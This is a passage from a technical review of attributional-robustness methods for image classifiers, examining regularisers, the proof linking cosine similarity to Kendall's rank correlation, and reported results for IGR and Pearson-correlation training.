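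### Shaping the map without the image as target

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argue against training the gradient to match the image because a map that resembles the image can put high scores in the wrong place. This happens when the object is darker than its surroundings or something bright lies outside it. For a black dog on snow, for example, the high scores would fall on the snow. Balasubramanian also co-wrote the ART paper, and the new method keeps ART's contrast between the true class and the runner-up but no longer uses the image as a target.

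In place of a target picture it uses a target shape. An object usually covers a small part of the image, so the true class's map should concentrate on few pixels, and the runner-up's map should have no focus at all. For a perturbed image $x'$, the method computes the IG map of each class from a black baseline and passes it through a softmax, which turns the $d$ scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Call the results $p^y$ for the true class and $p^j$ for the runner-up, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution, with $1/d$ at every pixel. The contrastive regulariser is

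$$L_{\text{con}} = \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p^{j}) - \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p^{y}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\log p^{y}_i - \log p^{j}_i\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising the loss flattens the runner-up's map and sharpens the true class's.

This term does not specify where the true class's map should peak. The divergence from uniform is about 1.0 for a four-pixel map with scores $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ and the same for $(0, 0, 3, 0)$. The method therefore does not rely on the brightness of the image, which avoids problems with dark objects on bright backgrounds, such as a black dog on snow. But the term also does nothing to keep the peak in the same place under attack.

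A second regulariser penalises changes in the pixels' IG scores when the image is perturbed. Let $A_i$ be the IG score of pixel $i$ in the original image and $\Delta_i$ the change caused by the perturbation. The penalty is $|\Delta_i|$ if the change opposes the original score, lowering a positive score or raising a negative one, and $|A_i \Delta_i|$ if it reinforces the score. For a pixel with a score of 0.5, a drop of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1, and a rise of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.05. Sarkar and colleagues reason that reinforcing a score does little harm and that important pixels need the most protection.

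The weighting barely penalizes large changes in low-scored pixels. If a pixel's score rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the penalty is only 0.001, yet the score is now eleven times as large and could carry the pixel past many others into the top $k$. Sarkar and colleagues themselves list such changes among the things that damage stability.

This is also a min-max method. The inner search has the same form as IG-SUM-NORM's and leaves out the contrastive term, which would require another IG map at every step. The outer step minimises the sum of the classification loss at the perturbed image and both regularisers.

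On the kind of networks Chen and colleagues used, the top-k overlap was 81.0% on MNIST, 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST, 77.2% on GTSRB and 69.5% on Flower, which is three to nine points higher than IG-SUM-NORM's. Kendall's correlation also improved on all four datasets, by 0.015 to 0.047. Removing either regulariser lowered the overlap by one to five points on the three datasets tested. None of the ablations in the main text removes both, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain with the search alone.

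Sarkar and colleagues compare their method with ART on the same wide residual architecture. They report an overlap of 95.5% versus ART's 79.8% on Flower and 92.1% versus 92.0% on GTSRB, with higher Kendall's correlations on both. They took ART's scores from the original paper because its code was not public. They report the median over test images, whereas Singh and colleagues report the average, and a few badly disrupted maps will lower an average much more than a median. This difference probably doesn't account for all of the large lead on Flower, but the GTSRB figures aren't enough to determine which method is better.

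## How cosine similarity is related to Kendall's rank correlation

In the ablation of ART, nearly all the gain in stability came from replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, even though the tests measured how well the maps' rankings survived an attack. Wang and Kong give a theoretical reason why training on cosine similarity might stabilise a ranking. They conclude in Theorem 1 that, on average, a map with a higher cosine similarity to a reference map also has a higher Kendall's correlation with it. They use this result to justify IGR, which trains on the cosine similarity between IG maps.

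### Why training can't use Kendall's correlation directly

Kendall's correlation depends only on the signs of score differences, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't optimize it directly. In the map (10, 9, 2, 1), for example, raising the second score from 9 to 9.5 brings it closer to overtaking the first but changes no sign, so the correlation stays the same.

One remedy is to replace the sign with the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Zheng, Zhang and Huang (2023), in *DiffKendall*, do this to train image classifiers that have to learn new classes from a few examples:

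$$\tilde\tau_\alpha(u,v) = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tanh\big(\alpha(u_i-u_j)\big)\tanh\big(\alpha(v_i-v_j)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 0.42 where two scores differ by 1 and about 0.0002 where they differ by 5, so training acts almost entirely on pairs that are close to swapping order. A larger $\alpha$ approximates the sign function more closely but leaves fewer pairs with a slope large enough to train on. *DT^2* (2026), which trains simulations to rank decision policies correctly, describes the same trade-off between matching Kendall's correlation closely and keeping gradients smooth.

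The sum also has a term for every pair of features. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs, and a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 input values, has about 11 billion. Cosine similarity takes one pass through the scores, so if it tracked the ranking, it could serve as a training target that needs much less computation.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Let $Y$ be a reference map and $X$ and $X'$ two other maps. In training, $Y$ would be the map of the clean image, and $X$ and $X'$ two maps that a perturbed image might have. The theorem has four assumptions:

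- The scores in $X$ and $X'$ are zero or positive, and those in $Y$ are positive. Wang and Kong justify this by the common practice of taking absolute values.
- $Y$ is random, while $X$ and $X'$ are fixed.
- A chain of maps leads from $X$ to $X'$. Each map in the chain comes from the one before by exchanging two entries or by multiplying one entry by a factor between 0 and 1.
- The cosine similarity with $Y$ never rises along the chain.

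The conclusion is that $\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$, where the average is over only those $Y$ that satisfy the last assumption. This restriction is essential because, if all orderings of $Y$ were equally likely, every pair of features would agree with $X$ as often as it disagreed, and the average Kendall's correlation would be zero for every $X$.

Wang and Kong searched numerically for a suitable chain but did not prove that one exists. They found one at least 80% of the time in up to 10 dimensions. They expect chains to be easier to find in higher dimensions, where there are many more candidates, but a full search there would take too much computation. In separate simulations of vectors with 10,000 entries, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity rose together.

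### Exchanging two entries

The first half of the proof covers a single exchange. Scale $X$ and $Y$ to length 1 and number the features so that $x_1 > x_2 > \dots > x_d$. Exchanging entries $p$ and $q$, with $p < q$, leaves the length of $X$ unchanged, so the cosine changes only through two products:

$$\cos(X,Y) - \cos(X',Y) = (x_p - x_q)(y_p - y_q).$$

Since $x_p > x_q$, the cosine falls only if $y_p > y_q$. In that case $X$ had the two features in the same order as $Y$, and $X'$ has them in the opposite order. The exchange also reverses the order of $p$ and $q$ relative to every feature ranked between them. Write $\Omega$ for the number of pairs that two maps order alike minus the number that they order oppositely. Then

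$$\Omega(X,Y) - \Omega(X',Y) = 2 + 2\sum_{p<i<q}\big[\operatorname{sign}(y_p-y_i) + \operatorname{sign}(y_i-y_q)\big].$$

Wang and Kong state that the expected value of this sum is not negative. In fact, no term can be negative, because each bracket equals 2 if $y_i$ lies between $y_q$ and $y_p$, and 0 if it lies above or below both. So an exchange that lowers the cosine also lowers Kendall's correlation for every $Y$, whatever its distribution.

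### Shrinking one entry

The second half of the proof is weaker. Wang and Kong multiply the largest entry $x_1$ by a factor $\alpha$ that puts it between $x_2$ and $x_3$. Only the order of features 1 and 2 changes, so $\Omega$ falls by 2 if $y_1 > y_2$ and rises by 2 if $y_1 < y_2$. They therefore have to show that, given that the cosine fell, $y_1 > y_2$ is at least as likely as $y_1 < y_2$.

Let $A$ be the length of the shrunken map. By dropping the terms for features 3 to $d$, Wang and Kong relax the condition on the cosine to

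$$y_1 \ge K y_2, \qquad K = \frac{(1-A)\,x_2}{(A-\alpha)\,x_1}.$$

If $K \ge 1$, then $y_1$ is certainly at least as large as $y_2$. If $K < 1$,

$$P(y_1 \ge y_2 \mid y_1 \ge K y_2) = \frac{P(y_1 \ge y_2)}{P(y_1 \ge K y_2)} \ge P(y_1 \ge y_2),$$

and they take the last probability to be at least ½.

That last step needs an assumption that the theorem does not state. The probability is ½ if the entries of $Y$ are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them doesn't change their joint distribution. Positive scores alone are not enough, because if feature 2 nearly always matters more than feature 1, the probability is close to 0. Pixels are not exchangeable in practice. For example, the corners of an MNIST image are almost always black and the centre often isn't. An IG map with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, which also violates the assumption of positive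 scores.

The proof also covers only the case where an entry drops past one neighbour, although the theorem allows it to drop past any number. In addition, the relaxed condition admits more reference maps than the theorem's original condition, and a probability of at least ½ over the larger set does not imply the same over the smaller one.

### Joining the steps into a chain

The theorem for longer chains does not follow by induction, although Wang and Kong write that it does so trivially, because each step of the proof averages over the reference maps for which that step lowers the cosine, and these sets differ from step to step. Imposing all the conditions at once can make the theorem false. In the following chain, the reference map is $Y = (10, 11, 1)$.

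| Map | Operation | Cosine with $Y$ | Kendall's correlation with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 1) | Start | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| (6, 9, 1) | First entry × 0.6 | 0.989 | 1 |
| (9, 6, 1) | First two entries exchanged | 0.970 | 0.33 |
| (3, 6, 1) | First entry × ⅓ | 0.960 | 1 |

Every operation is permitted and lowers the cosine, but Kendall's correlation ends higher than it started. This rise does not result from a particular choice of $Y$. The exchange in the middle lowers the cosine only if $y_2 > y_1$, and every such $Y$ orders the first two features as the last map does rather than as the first does. Averaged over all reference maps that satisfy the chain's conditions, Kendall's correlation therefore rises by ⅔.

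A simpler version of the theorem does hold. It drops the chain and assumes exchangeable entries. Scale $X$ and $X'$ to length 1 and let $D = X - X'$, so that $X$ has the higher cosine with $Y$ exactly when $D \cdot Y > 0$. Take two features that $X$ ranks $i$ above $j$ and $X'$ ranks $j$ above $i$, which implies $D_i > D_j$. Now take any $Y$ with $D \cdot Y > 0$ in which $y_i < y_j$, and swap these two entries. The swap increases $D \cdot Y$, so the new map still has a higher cosine with $X$, and by exchangeability it is just as likely as the old one. Among the reference maps closer in angle to $X$, then, feature $i$ outranks feature $j$ at least half the time. The same holds for every pair on which $X$ and $X'$ disagree, and adding up the pairs gives

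$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(X,Y) - \tau(X',Y) \,\big|\, \cos(X,Y) > \cos(X',Y)\big] \ge 0.$$

This argument also works for maps with negative scores and for entries that fall many places in the ranking. So Wang and Kong's conclusion is correct for averages, provided that all features are equally likely to be important.

### Single maps can go the other way

For a particular reference map, the map with the higher cosine can have a much worse ranking. Let $Y = (10, 3, 2, 1)$.

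| Map | Cosine with $Y$ | Kendall's correlation with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 2, 3) | 0.965 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.923 | 1 |

The first map reverses the order of the last three features, and the second keeps the whole order but reduces the largest score. A loss designed to maximise the cosine would be lower for the first map.

The large score is responsible, because it accounts for 100 of the 114 units in the squared length of $Y$. A map that reproduces this score, has the same length as $Y$ and has no negative scores will have a cosine of at least 0.88 with $Y$, however it ranks the other features. Kendall's correlation gives the large score no extra weight, because every feature appears in the same number of pairs. If a map with $d$ features keeps its top feature in place and reverses the order of the rest, its correlation with the original is $4/d - 1$, which is 0 for four features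 and −0.99 for 784.

Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in the internal features of image classifiers. In their example, a typical dog has the feature values (1, 0.28, 0.2) and a typical wolf has (1, 0.25, 0.28). A new image with the values (0.8, 0.27, 0.22) ranks its features in the same order as the dog, but its cosine similarity to the wolf is slightly higher. When they replaced cosine similarity with Kendall's correlation at test time, without changing the networks, average accuracy rose on all six test sets, by 0.9 to 4.6 percentage points. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) recommends questioning the use of cosine similarity for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, when a few values are extreme. It suggests considering a rank correlation, which limits the influence of outliers.

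The two measures can also disagree when a map has many nearly equal scores, because tiny changes can reorder these scores and lower Kendall's correlation while barely changing the cosine. *Faking feature importance* (2022) counts this insensitivity as an advantage of the cosine, which it may be for someone who looks only at the brightest pixels. But a high cosine therefore shows little about the order of the low-scored pixels, which make up most of the pairs in Kendall's correlation.

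### An exact formula for jointly normal scores

For one class of maps, a classical formula links the two measures exactly. Suppose that the two scores of each feature, one from each map, are an independent draw from a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The expected Kendall's correlation is then

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho).$$

If the scores in two maps are jointly normal with correlation $\rho = \cos\theta$, the maps rank two features in opposite orders with probability $\theta/\pi$. Kendall's correlation is therefore $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, or equivalently $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$, and it falls linearly as the angle grows. The cosine barely changes at small angles, so a small drop in cosine from 1 corresponds to a large loss of rank agreement. A cosine of 0.99 gives a Kendall's correlation of 0.91, 0.9 gives 0.71, and 0.5 gives 0.33. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation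 graphs* (2020) states the formula for the wider family of elliptical distributions, which includes the normal.

The $\rho$ in the formula is the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity of the two maps after subtracting each map's mean (*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, 2012). If both maps already have a mean of zero, their cosine similarity therefore equals $\rho$, apart from sampling error. Signed gradients can plausibly have a mean of zero because their positive and negative entries can cancel, but absolute values cannot.

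Taking absolute values changes both measures. For normal scores with mean zero and equal variances, the cosine between the absolute maps is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\arcsin\rho\Big),$$

and their Kendall's correlation is the square of the signed value.

| Correlation of signed scores | Kendall's, signed maps | Cosine, absolute maps | Kendall's, absolute maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
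| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Cosine similarity and Kendall's rank correlation rise together, which fits Wang and Kong's conclusion, but the cosine has to be very close to 1 before the ranking is stable. Two unrelated absolute-value saliency maps already have a cosine of 0.64, and a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to a Kendall's correlation of only about 0.5.

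The formula also assumes that all features are equally stable. *Kendall Correlation Coefficient for non-Identically Distributed Variables* (2026) extends it to features with different correlations $t_i$, where each pair contributes $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\big((t_i+t_j)/2\big)$. An attack that leaves half the scores untouched and makes the other half random gives an average correlation of 0.5 and a Kendall's correlation of 0.42, while one that disturbs all the scores equally, to a correlation of 0.5, gives a Kendall's correlation of 0.33. The cosine is about 0.5 in both cases, so even for normal scores it does not determine Kendall's correlation.

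### Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation as alternatives

Wang and Kong object to training on an $L_p$ distance, such as Euclidean distance, because two maps can be equally far from the original but rank the features very differently. If the original map is (10, 3, 2, 1), the maps (12, 5, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from it, but their Kendall's correlations with the original are 1 and 0, respectively. The R2ET paper by Chen and colleagues includes examples from trained models, such as an image for which a perturbed map closer to the original kept 36% of the original's top 50 features, while a more distant map kept 92%.

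Cosine similarity has the same problem, since two maps can have the same cosine with a third but match its ranking differently. The maps (5.2, 3, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2, 3) both have a cosine of 0.965 with (10, 3, 2, 1), but their Kendall's correlations with it are again 1 and 0. When maps are scaled to length 1, cosine and Euclidean distance always agree on which map is closer, so the cosine's only advantage is that it ignores overall scale, as a ranking does. That is still a good reason to prefer it for training, because the Euclidean losses did poorly in the ART ablation.

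A little independent evidence also supports this. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara used several measures to rank six ways of handling unbalanced training data by how much they distorted feature scores from SHAP, another attribution method. The ranking by cosine had a Kendall's correlation of 0.60 with the ranking by Kendall's correlation, compared with 0.20 for the ranking by either of two $L_p$ distances. Six treatments give only 15 pairs to compare, so the difference amounts to three pairs.

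The other candidate is the Pearson correlation, which Ivankay and colleagues chose because they considered it a good proxy for rank correlations. Wang and Kong argue that it becomes unstable when a map's scores vary little, because the formula then divides by a standard deviation close to zero. Adding or subtracting the same small perturbation can then produce correlations of opposite sign.

The calculation is correct, but Kendall's correlation behaves the same way. For example, adding the perturbation (−0.02, 0, 0.02) to the nearly flat map (5.01, 5.00, 4.99) gives (4.99, 5.00, 5.01). This reverses the ranking, and both Pearson and Kendall's correlation are −1. Subtracting the perturbation preserves the ranking, and both are 1. The cosine exceeds 0.9999 in both cases. It is stable here because the order of the scores hardly affects it, which is a disadvantage in a substitute for a rank correlation.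 Saliency maps are also rarely nearly flat, since a few pixels usually score much higher than the rest.

Wang and Kong's simulation gives their choice some support, because Pearson correlations were more scattered against Kendall's than cosines were. That result must depend on how they generated the vectors. With 10,000 independent, jointly normal scores, Kendall's correlation would typically lie within about 0.01 of the value that the arcsine formula gives for the Pearson correlation, so there would be almost no scatter. The instability also didn't prevent Ivankay and colleagues from training on Pearson correlation. They report more stable rankings than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and comparable ones on three other datasets. The theory favours both measures over Euclidean distance but doesn't settle which of the two is better. *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient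 r and Salton's cosine measure* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion in citation analysis, where the two often differ negligibly but one can't know in advance when the difference will matter.

### What a high cosine guarantees for one image

The theorem first fixes the two maps being compared, then averages over random reference maps. An attacker instead starts with a known clean map, then searches for the perturbation that most disrupts its ranking. If some perturbations scramble the ranking while keeping the cosine similarity high, this search can find them, however rare they are.

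A cosine does protect some pairs of features in every case. Scale the clean and perturbed maps to length 1 and let their cosine be $c$. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, and the difference between two features' scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance. Two features therefore keep their order if their scores on the clean map differ by more than

$$2\sqrt{1-c}.$$

For a cosine of 0.99, this threshold is 0.2. A typical score (the root mean square) on a 784-pixel map of length 1 is about 0.036, so the guarantee covers only pairs whose scores differ by more than five times that amount. Even at a cosine of 0.9999, the threshold is 0.02, which is more than half a typical score, and the scores of most pairs of low-scored pixels differ by less than that.

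The later *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) has the same limit. It derives upper bounds on how far an attack can move a map, assuming the map changes almost linearly near the image, and tests them against more than 10 million attacks. The bounds are for Euclidean and cosine distance, so they protect the order of two features only if the gap between their scores is wide enough, and R2ET's loss widens these gaps directly.

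## Training with cosine similarity between integrated-gradient maps

IGR penalises the angle between the IG maps of an image and a perturbed copy. Wang and Kong designed it as an extra term for adversarial training. Two years earlier, Ivankay and colleagues trained on the Pearson correlation between such maps, a closely related measure. The two losses differ more in how they choose the perturbed copy than in how they compare the maps. Ivankay and colleagues search for a copy that disrupts the map, while Wang and Kong reuse the one from adversarial training.

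### The Pearson-correlation loss

Ivankay and colleagues turn the Pearson correlation $r$ into a loss that is 0 for perfectly correlated maps and 1 for exactly opposed ones:

$$\mathrm{PCL}(u,v) = \frac{1 - r(u,v)}{2}.$$

They use it in two objectives. Adversarial attributional training (AAT) classifies the clean image and adds the worst-case change in the map:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x'} \mathrm{PCL}\big(\mathrm{IG}(x'), \mathrm{IG}(x)\big)\Big].$$

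AdvAAT moves the classification loss inside the maximum, so that one search attacks the prediction and the map together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y;\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{PCL}\big(\mathrm{IG}(x'), \mathrm{IG}(x)\big)\big\}\Big].$$

The AAT search stops if the predicted class changes, because an attribution attack must leave the prediction unchanged. Both searches take seven steps. Each step differentiates an IG map with respect to the pixels, using softplus only for the second derivatives. Training starts from a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

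Ivankay and colleagues report averages over three runs. Top-k overlap covers the top 50 pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 300 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Attacked accuracy is again the accuracy on images perturbed to cause misclassification.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Top-k overlap | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
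| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 12.1% | 43% | 0.10 |
| | AT | 98.9% | 92.7% | 52% | 0.19 |
| | AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 0.72 |
| | AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 77% | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 91.5% | 11.0% | 43% | 0.20 |
| | AT | 87.1% | 69.9% | 71% | 0.58 |
| | AAT | 89.8% | 0.01% | 80% | 0.82 |
| | AdvAAT | 86.7% | 41.4% | 81% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.0% | 17% | −0.02 |
| | AT | 80.3% | 43.9% | 66% | 0.66 |
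| | AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 86% | 0.70 |
| | AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 90% | 0.71 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.5% | 14.7% | 39% | 0.19 |
| | AT | 94.9% | 66.7% | 72% | 0.64 |
| | AAT | 95.6% | 26.9% | 75% | 0.79 |
| | AdvAAT | 91.7% | 65.9% | 84% | 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8% | 0.20 |
| | AT | 80.0% | 68.2% | 81% | 0.78 |
| | AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 91% | 0.78 |
| | AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 90% | 0.79 |

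Kendall's correlation on MNIST rises from 0.19 with adversarial training to over 0.7. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, top-k overlap improves by 9 to 24 points, but Kendall's correlation hardly changes. Both losses reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 16 points compared with ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT reduces it by less than one point and adversarial training by nine.

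A larger weight $\lambda$ made the maps on Fashion-MNIST more stable up to about $\lambda = 1$, after which the benefit levelled off. With AdvAAT, accuracy under attack fell as $\lambda$ rose, so there is some trade-off between map stability and accuracy under attack.

These scores come from a weak test, because the evaluation attack takes only seven steps, with the same size limit as in training. It does have a different target, the top-k overlap instead of the Pearson correlation. Wang and Kong later attacked their own AdvAAT networks with 200 steps and measured a Kendall's correlation of 0.38 on MNIST and 0.58 on Fashion-MNIST. They also used a different architecture, so the longer attack may not account for the whole drop.

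### The IGR objective and algorithm

IGR adds the cosine term to a robust classification loss $\mathcal{L}$, with $\tilde x$ for the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde x, y;\theta) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big)\Big].$$

For every batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the IG map of each clean image for its true class, from a black baseline.
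2. Starting from the image plus uniform random noise, run PGD to find a perturbed image $\tilde x$ that damages the prediction.
3. Compute the IG map of $\tilde x$, again for the true class.
4. Add $\lambda$ times one minus the cosine of the two maps to the classification loss.
5. Update the weights.

Without the cosine term, this is ordinary min-max training. Wang and Kong combine IGR with three versions of it, the standard one (AT), TRADES and MART. TRADES also penalises divergence between the class probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, and it searches for the perturbation that maximises this divergence. MART uses a similar penalty but weights it more heavily for images that the network classifies with little confidence. Like AT, it searches for the perturbation that maximises the classification loss.

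The ideal perturbed image for IGR would be the one that turns the map furthest:

$$\tilde x = \arg\max_{x'}\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(x'))\big).$$

Wang and Kong define the worst-case penalty but do not compute it, because finding the worst-case image would take a second search with an IG map at every step. Reusing an image avoids that search, but the penalty at that image cannot exceed the worst-case penalty. Reducing it to zero therefore does not establish how the map behaves elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

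A two-pixel model illustrates the gap. Let the class score be $f(x) = 5x_1 + 500x_2^2$, let the image be $(1, 0)$, and allow each pixel to move by 0.1. To lower the score, an attacker reduces $x_1$ to 0.9 and leaves $x_2$ at 0, where the second term is smallest. The IG map goes from $(5, 0)$ to $(4.5, 0)$, its direction is unchanged, and the IGR penalty is zero. An attacker who wants to move the map raises $x_2$ to 0.1. The map becomes $(5, 5)$, at 45 degrees to the original, but the score doubles, which makes the prediction safer, so IGR would never train on that image.

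A prediction attack tries to change the predicted class, which an attribution attack must leave unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Kong's adversarially trained network correctly classifies only 38% of test images after a prediction attack, so many of the pairs that IGR compares during training probably include an image that an attribution attacker could not use.

### Angle for the map, length for the prediction

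Wang and Kong justify adding the cosine term to adversarial training, and not replacing adversarial training with it, by a geometric argument. Suppose that every IG score is zero or positive and that the class score of the black baseline is zero. By completeness the IG scores then add up to the class score, and a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as the length of the vector they form:

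$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_2 \le \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_y(x).$$

A long map therefore guarantees a high class score. On this view, the stability of the prediction depends on the map's length, while the stability of the feature ranking depends on its direction. Adversarial training lengthens the map at the perturbed image but doesn't control its direction. A network therefore also needs a cosine loss, which controls the direction but doesn't lengthen the map.

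The inequality fails once scores can be negative. The map $(10, -9)$ has a length of 13.5, but its scores add up to a class score of only 1. Wang and Kong make the scores non-negative in the usual way, by taking absolute values when they rank features. This violates the inequality's other assumption, that the scores add up to the class score.

Even for non-negative maps, length is a poor indicator of the class score. If each of an image's 784 pixels has an attribution of 0.01, the map has a length of 0.28 and the class score is 7.84. If one pixel has an attribution of 0.28 and the rest have zero, the length is the same but the class score is only 0.28. A high class score also doesn't determine the prediction, which depends on the gap between that score and those of the other classes.

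Ivankay and colleagues' results on MNIST networks support the conclusion better than the argument for it does. Adversarial training gave an attacked accuracy of 92.7% and a Kendall's correlation of 0.19. AAT, which never trains on a prediction attack, gave 0.0% and 0.72. A network can evidently have either kind of robustness without the other, and AdvAAT, which trains for both, achieved a good deal of each.

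### Neurons that stay on or off

A second argument concerns the hidden units of a ReLU network, which are on when their input is positive and off otherwise. Wang and Kong's Proposition 1 relates the cosine between two IG maps to the share of units that are on for both images. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x) + c$.

Every point on the path from a black image to $x$ is a multiple $tx$ of the image, and $w_i \cdot (tx)$ has the same sign for all positive $t$. Each unit is thus on for the whole path or off for the whole path, and the IG score of a pixel is simply its value times the gradient. Wang and Kong then assume that the pixel values within each image are nearly equal, so that multiplying by them only rescales the gradient. They also assume that the weights $w_i$ and $u_i$ are independent draws from normal distributions with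 mean zero. In high dimensions the weight vectors of different units are then almost perpendicular, and only units that are on for both images contribute much to the dot product of the two gradients. With many units, the result is

$$\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)) \approx \frac{P(\text{on for } x \text{ and } \tilde x)}{\sqrt{P(\text{on for } x)\,P(\text{on for } \tilde x)}}.$$

Wang and Kong call the right side activation consistency. If 50 of 100 units are on for the clean image, 50 are on for the perturbed image, and 45 are on for both, the activation consistency is 45/50, or 0.9.

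Under these assumptions, a unit with normally distributed weights is on for any given image with probability ½, and on for both of two images at an angle $\theta$ with probability $(\pi - \theta)/2\pi$. The right side is therefore $1 - \theta/\pi$, which depends only on the two images, so training can't change it. The proposition applies to a network at random initialisation. It can't establish that IGR makes units more consistent, because the weights are no longer independent and random after training.

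The measurements confirm that the proposition doesn't apply to trained networks. Images without negative pixel values are at most 90 degrees apart, so the proposition's formula can't give less than 0.5, but Wang and Kong measured 0.40 for adversarial training on MNIST.

A simpler reason to expect some connection is that ReLU gradients change only when a unit switches on or off. If the same units are on at corresponding points of the two IG paths, the averaged gradients are identical, and the maps differ only because IG multiplies these gradients by slightly different pixel values. This holds for deep networks and for any weights.

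In Wang and Kong's experiments, IGR raised activation consistency for all three training methods on all three datasets, with the largest increases for TRADES. But higher consistency did not always bring a more stable ranking. For adversarial training on MNIST, consistency rose from 0.40 to 0.43 while Kendall's correlation fell. For MART on Fashion-MNIST, consistency rose from 0.67 to 0.69, but Kendall's correlation gained less than 0.01 and the top-k overlap fell slightly.

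### Stability with AT, TRADES and MART

Wang and Kong trained networks with and without IGR, keeping the other settings the same. They used a network with four convolutional layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They then ran 200 steps of Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ attack on the IG maps, with $k = 100$ on the first two datasets and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Base method | Top-k overlap | With IGR | Kendall's correlation | With IGR |
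|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 34.35% | 33.40% | 0.1846 | 0.1582 |
| | TRADES | 36.37% | 56.13% | 0.2127 | 0.4537 |
| | MART | 32.50% | 37.34% | 0.1261 | 0.1854 |
| Fashion-MNIST | AT | 32.00% | 53.36% | 0.1516 | 0.3750 |
| | TRADES | 57.01% | 80.62% | 0.2582 | 0.6565 |
| | MART | 58.57% | 57.97% | 0.4262 | 0.4317 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 72.21% | 73.37% | 0.5578 | 0.5775 |
| | TRADES | 78.28% | 80.26% | 0.6903 | 0.6940 |
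| | MART | 76.11% | 76.56% | 0.6192 | 0.6328 |

IGR improved the score in 15 of the 18 comparisons, although Wang and Kong summarize the results as an improvement for every base method on both measures. Both scores got worse for AT on MNIST, which they elsewhere describe as a less significant improvement, and the overlap got slightly worse for MART on Fashion-MNIST.

TRADES on MNIST, TRADES on Fashion-MNIST and AT on Fashion-MNIST account for nearly all of the benefit. The largest gain is from 0.258 to 0.657, for TRADES on Fashion-MNIST. Little of that gain carries over to CIFAR-10, the only dataset of the three with natural photographs, where IGR adds 0.004 to TRADES. The top-k overlap there improves by two percentage points, or 20 of the 1,000 highest scores. IG-SUM-NORM, which runs a search on the map, does about as well as TRADES alone, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.690.

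It is unclear why TRADES benefits so much more than MART. Both penalise changes in the predicted probabilities, but TRADES searches for the image whose probabilities differ most from those of the clean image, while MART searches for the image with the highest classification loss. Perhaps the TRADES images also change the maps more, which would make them more useful for training with IGR. Training MART with TRADES's perturbed images would test this.

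Random variation is a further problem because Wang and Kong report no error bars. Ivankay and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network from seven kinds of initial weights. After adversarial training, all seven had a clean accuracy of about 99%, but the Kendall's correlation of their gradient maps under attack ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. With AAT, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.28. IG maps may vary less than gradient maps, since they average over a path. Still, the drop of 0.026 for AT on MNIST and the gains of 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere are too small to be evidence that IGR hurts or helps. Only the large gains are likely to recur in repeated runs, and even the gain of 0.24 on MNIST would be more convincing with several seeds.

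Wang and Kong's attack can change each pixel in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is far too much to be imperceptible. Ivankay and colleagues allowed 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Wang and Kong also attacked each image five times and averaged the scores, whereas a real attacker would keep the most damaging result.

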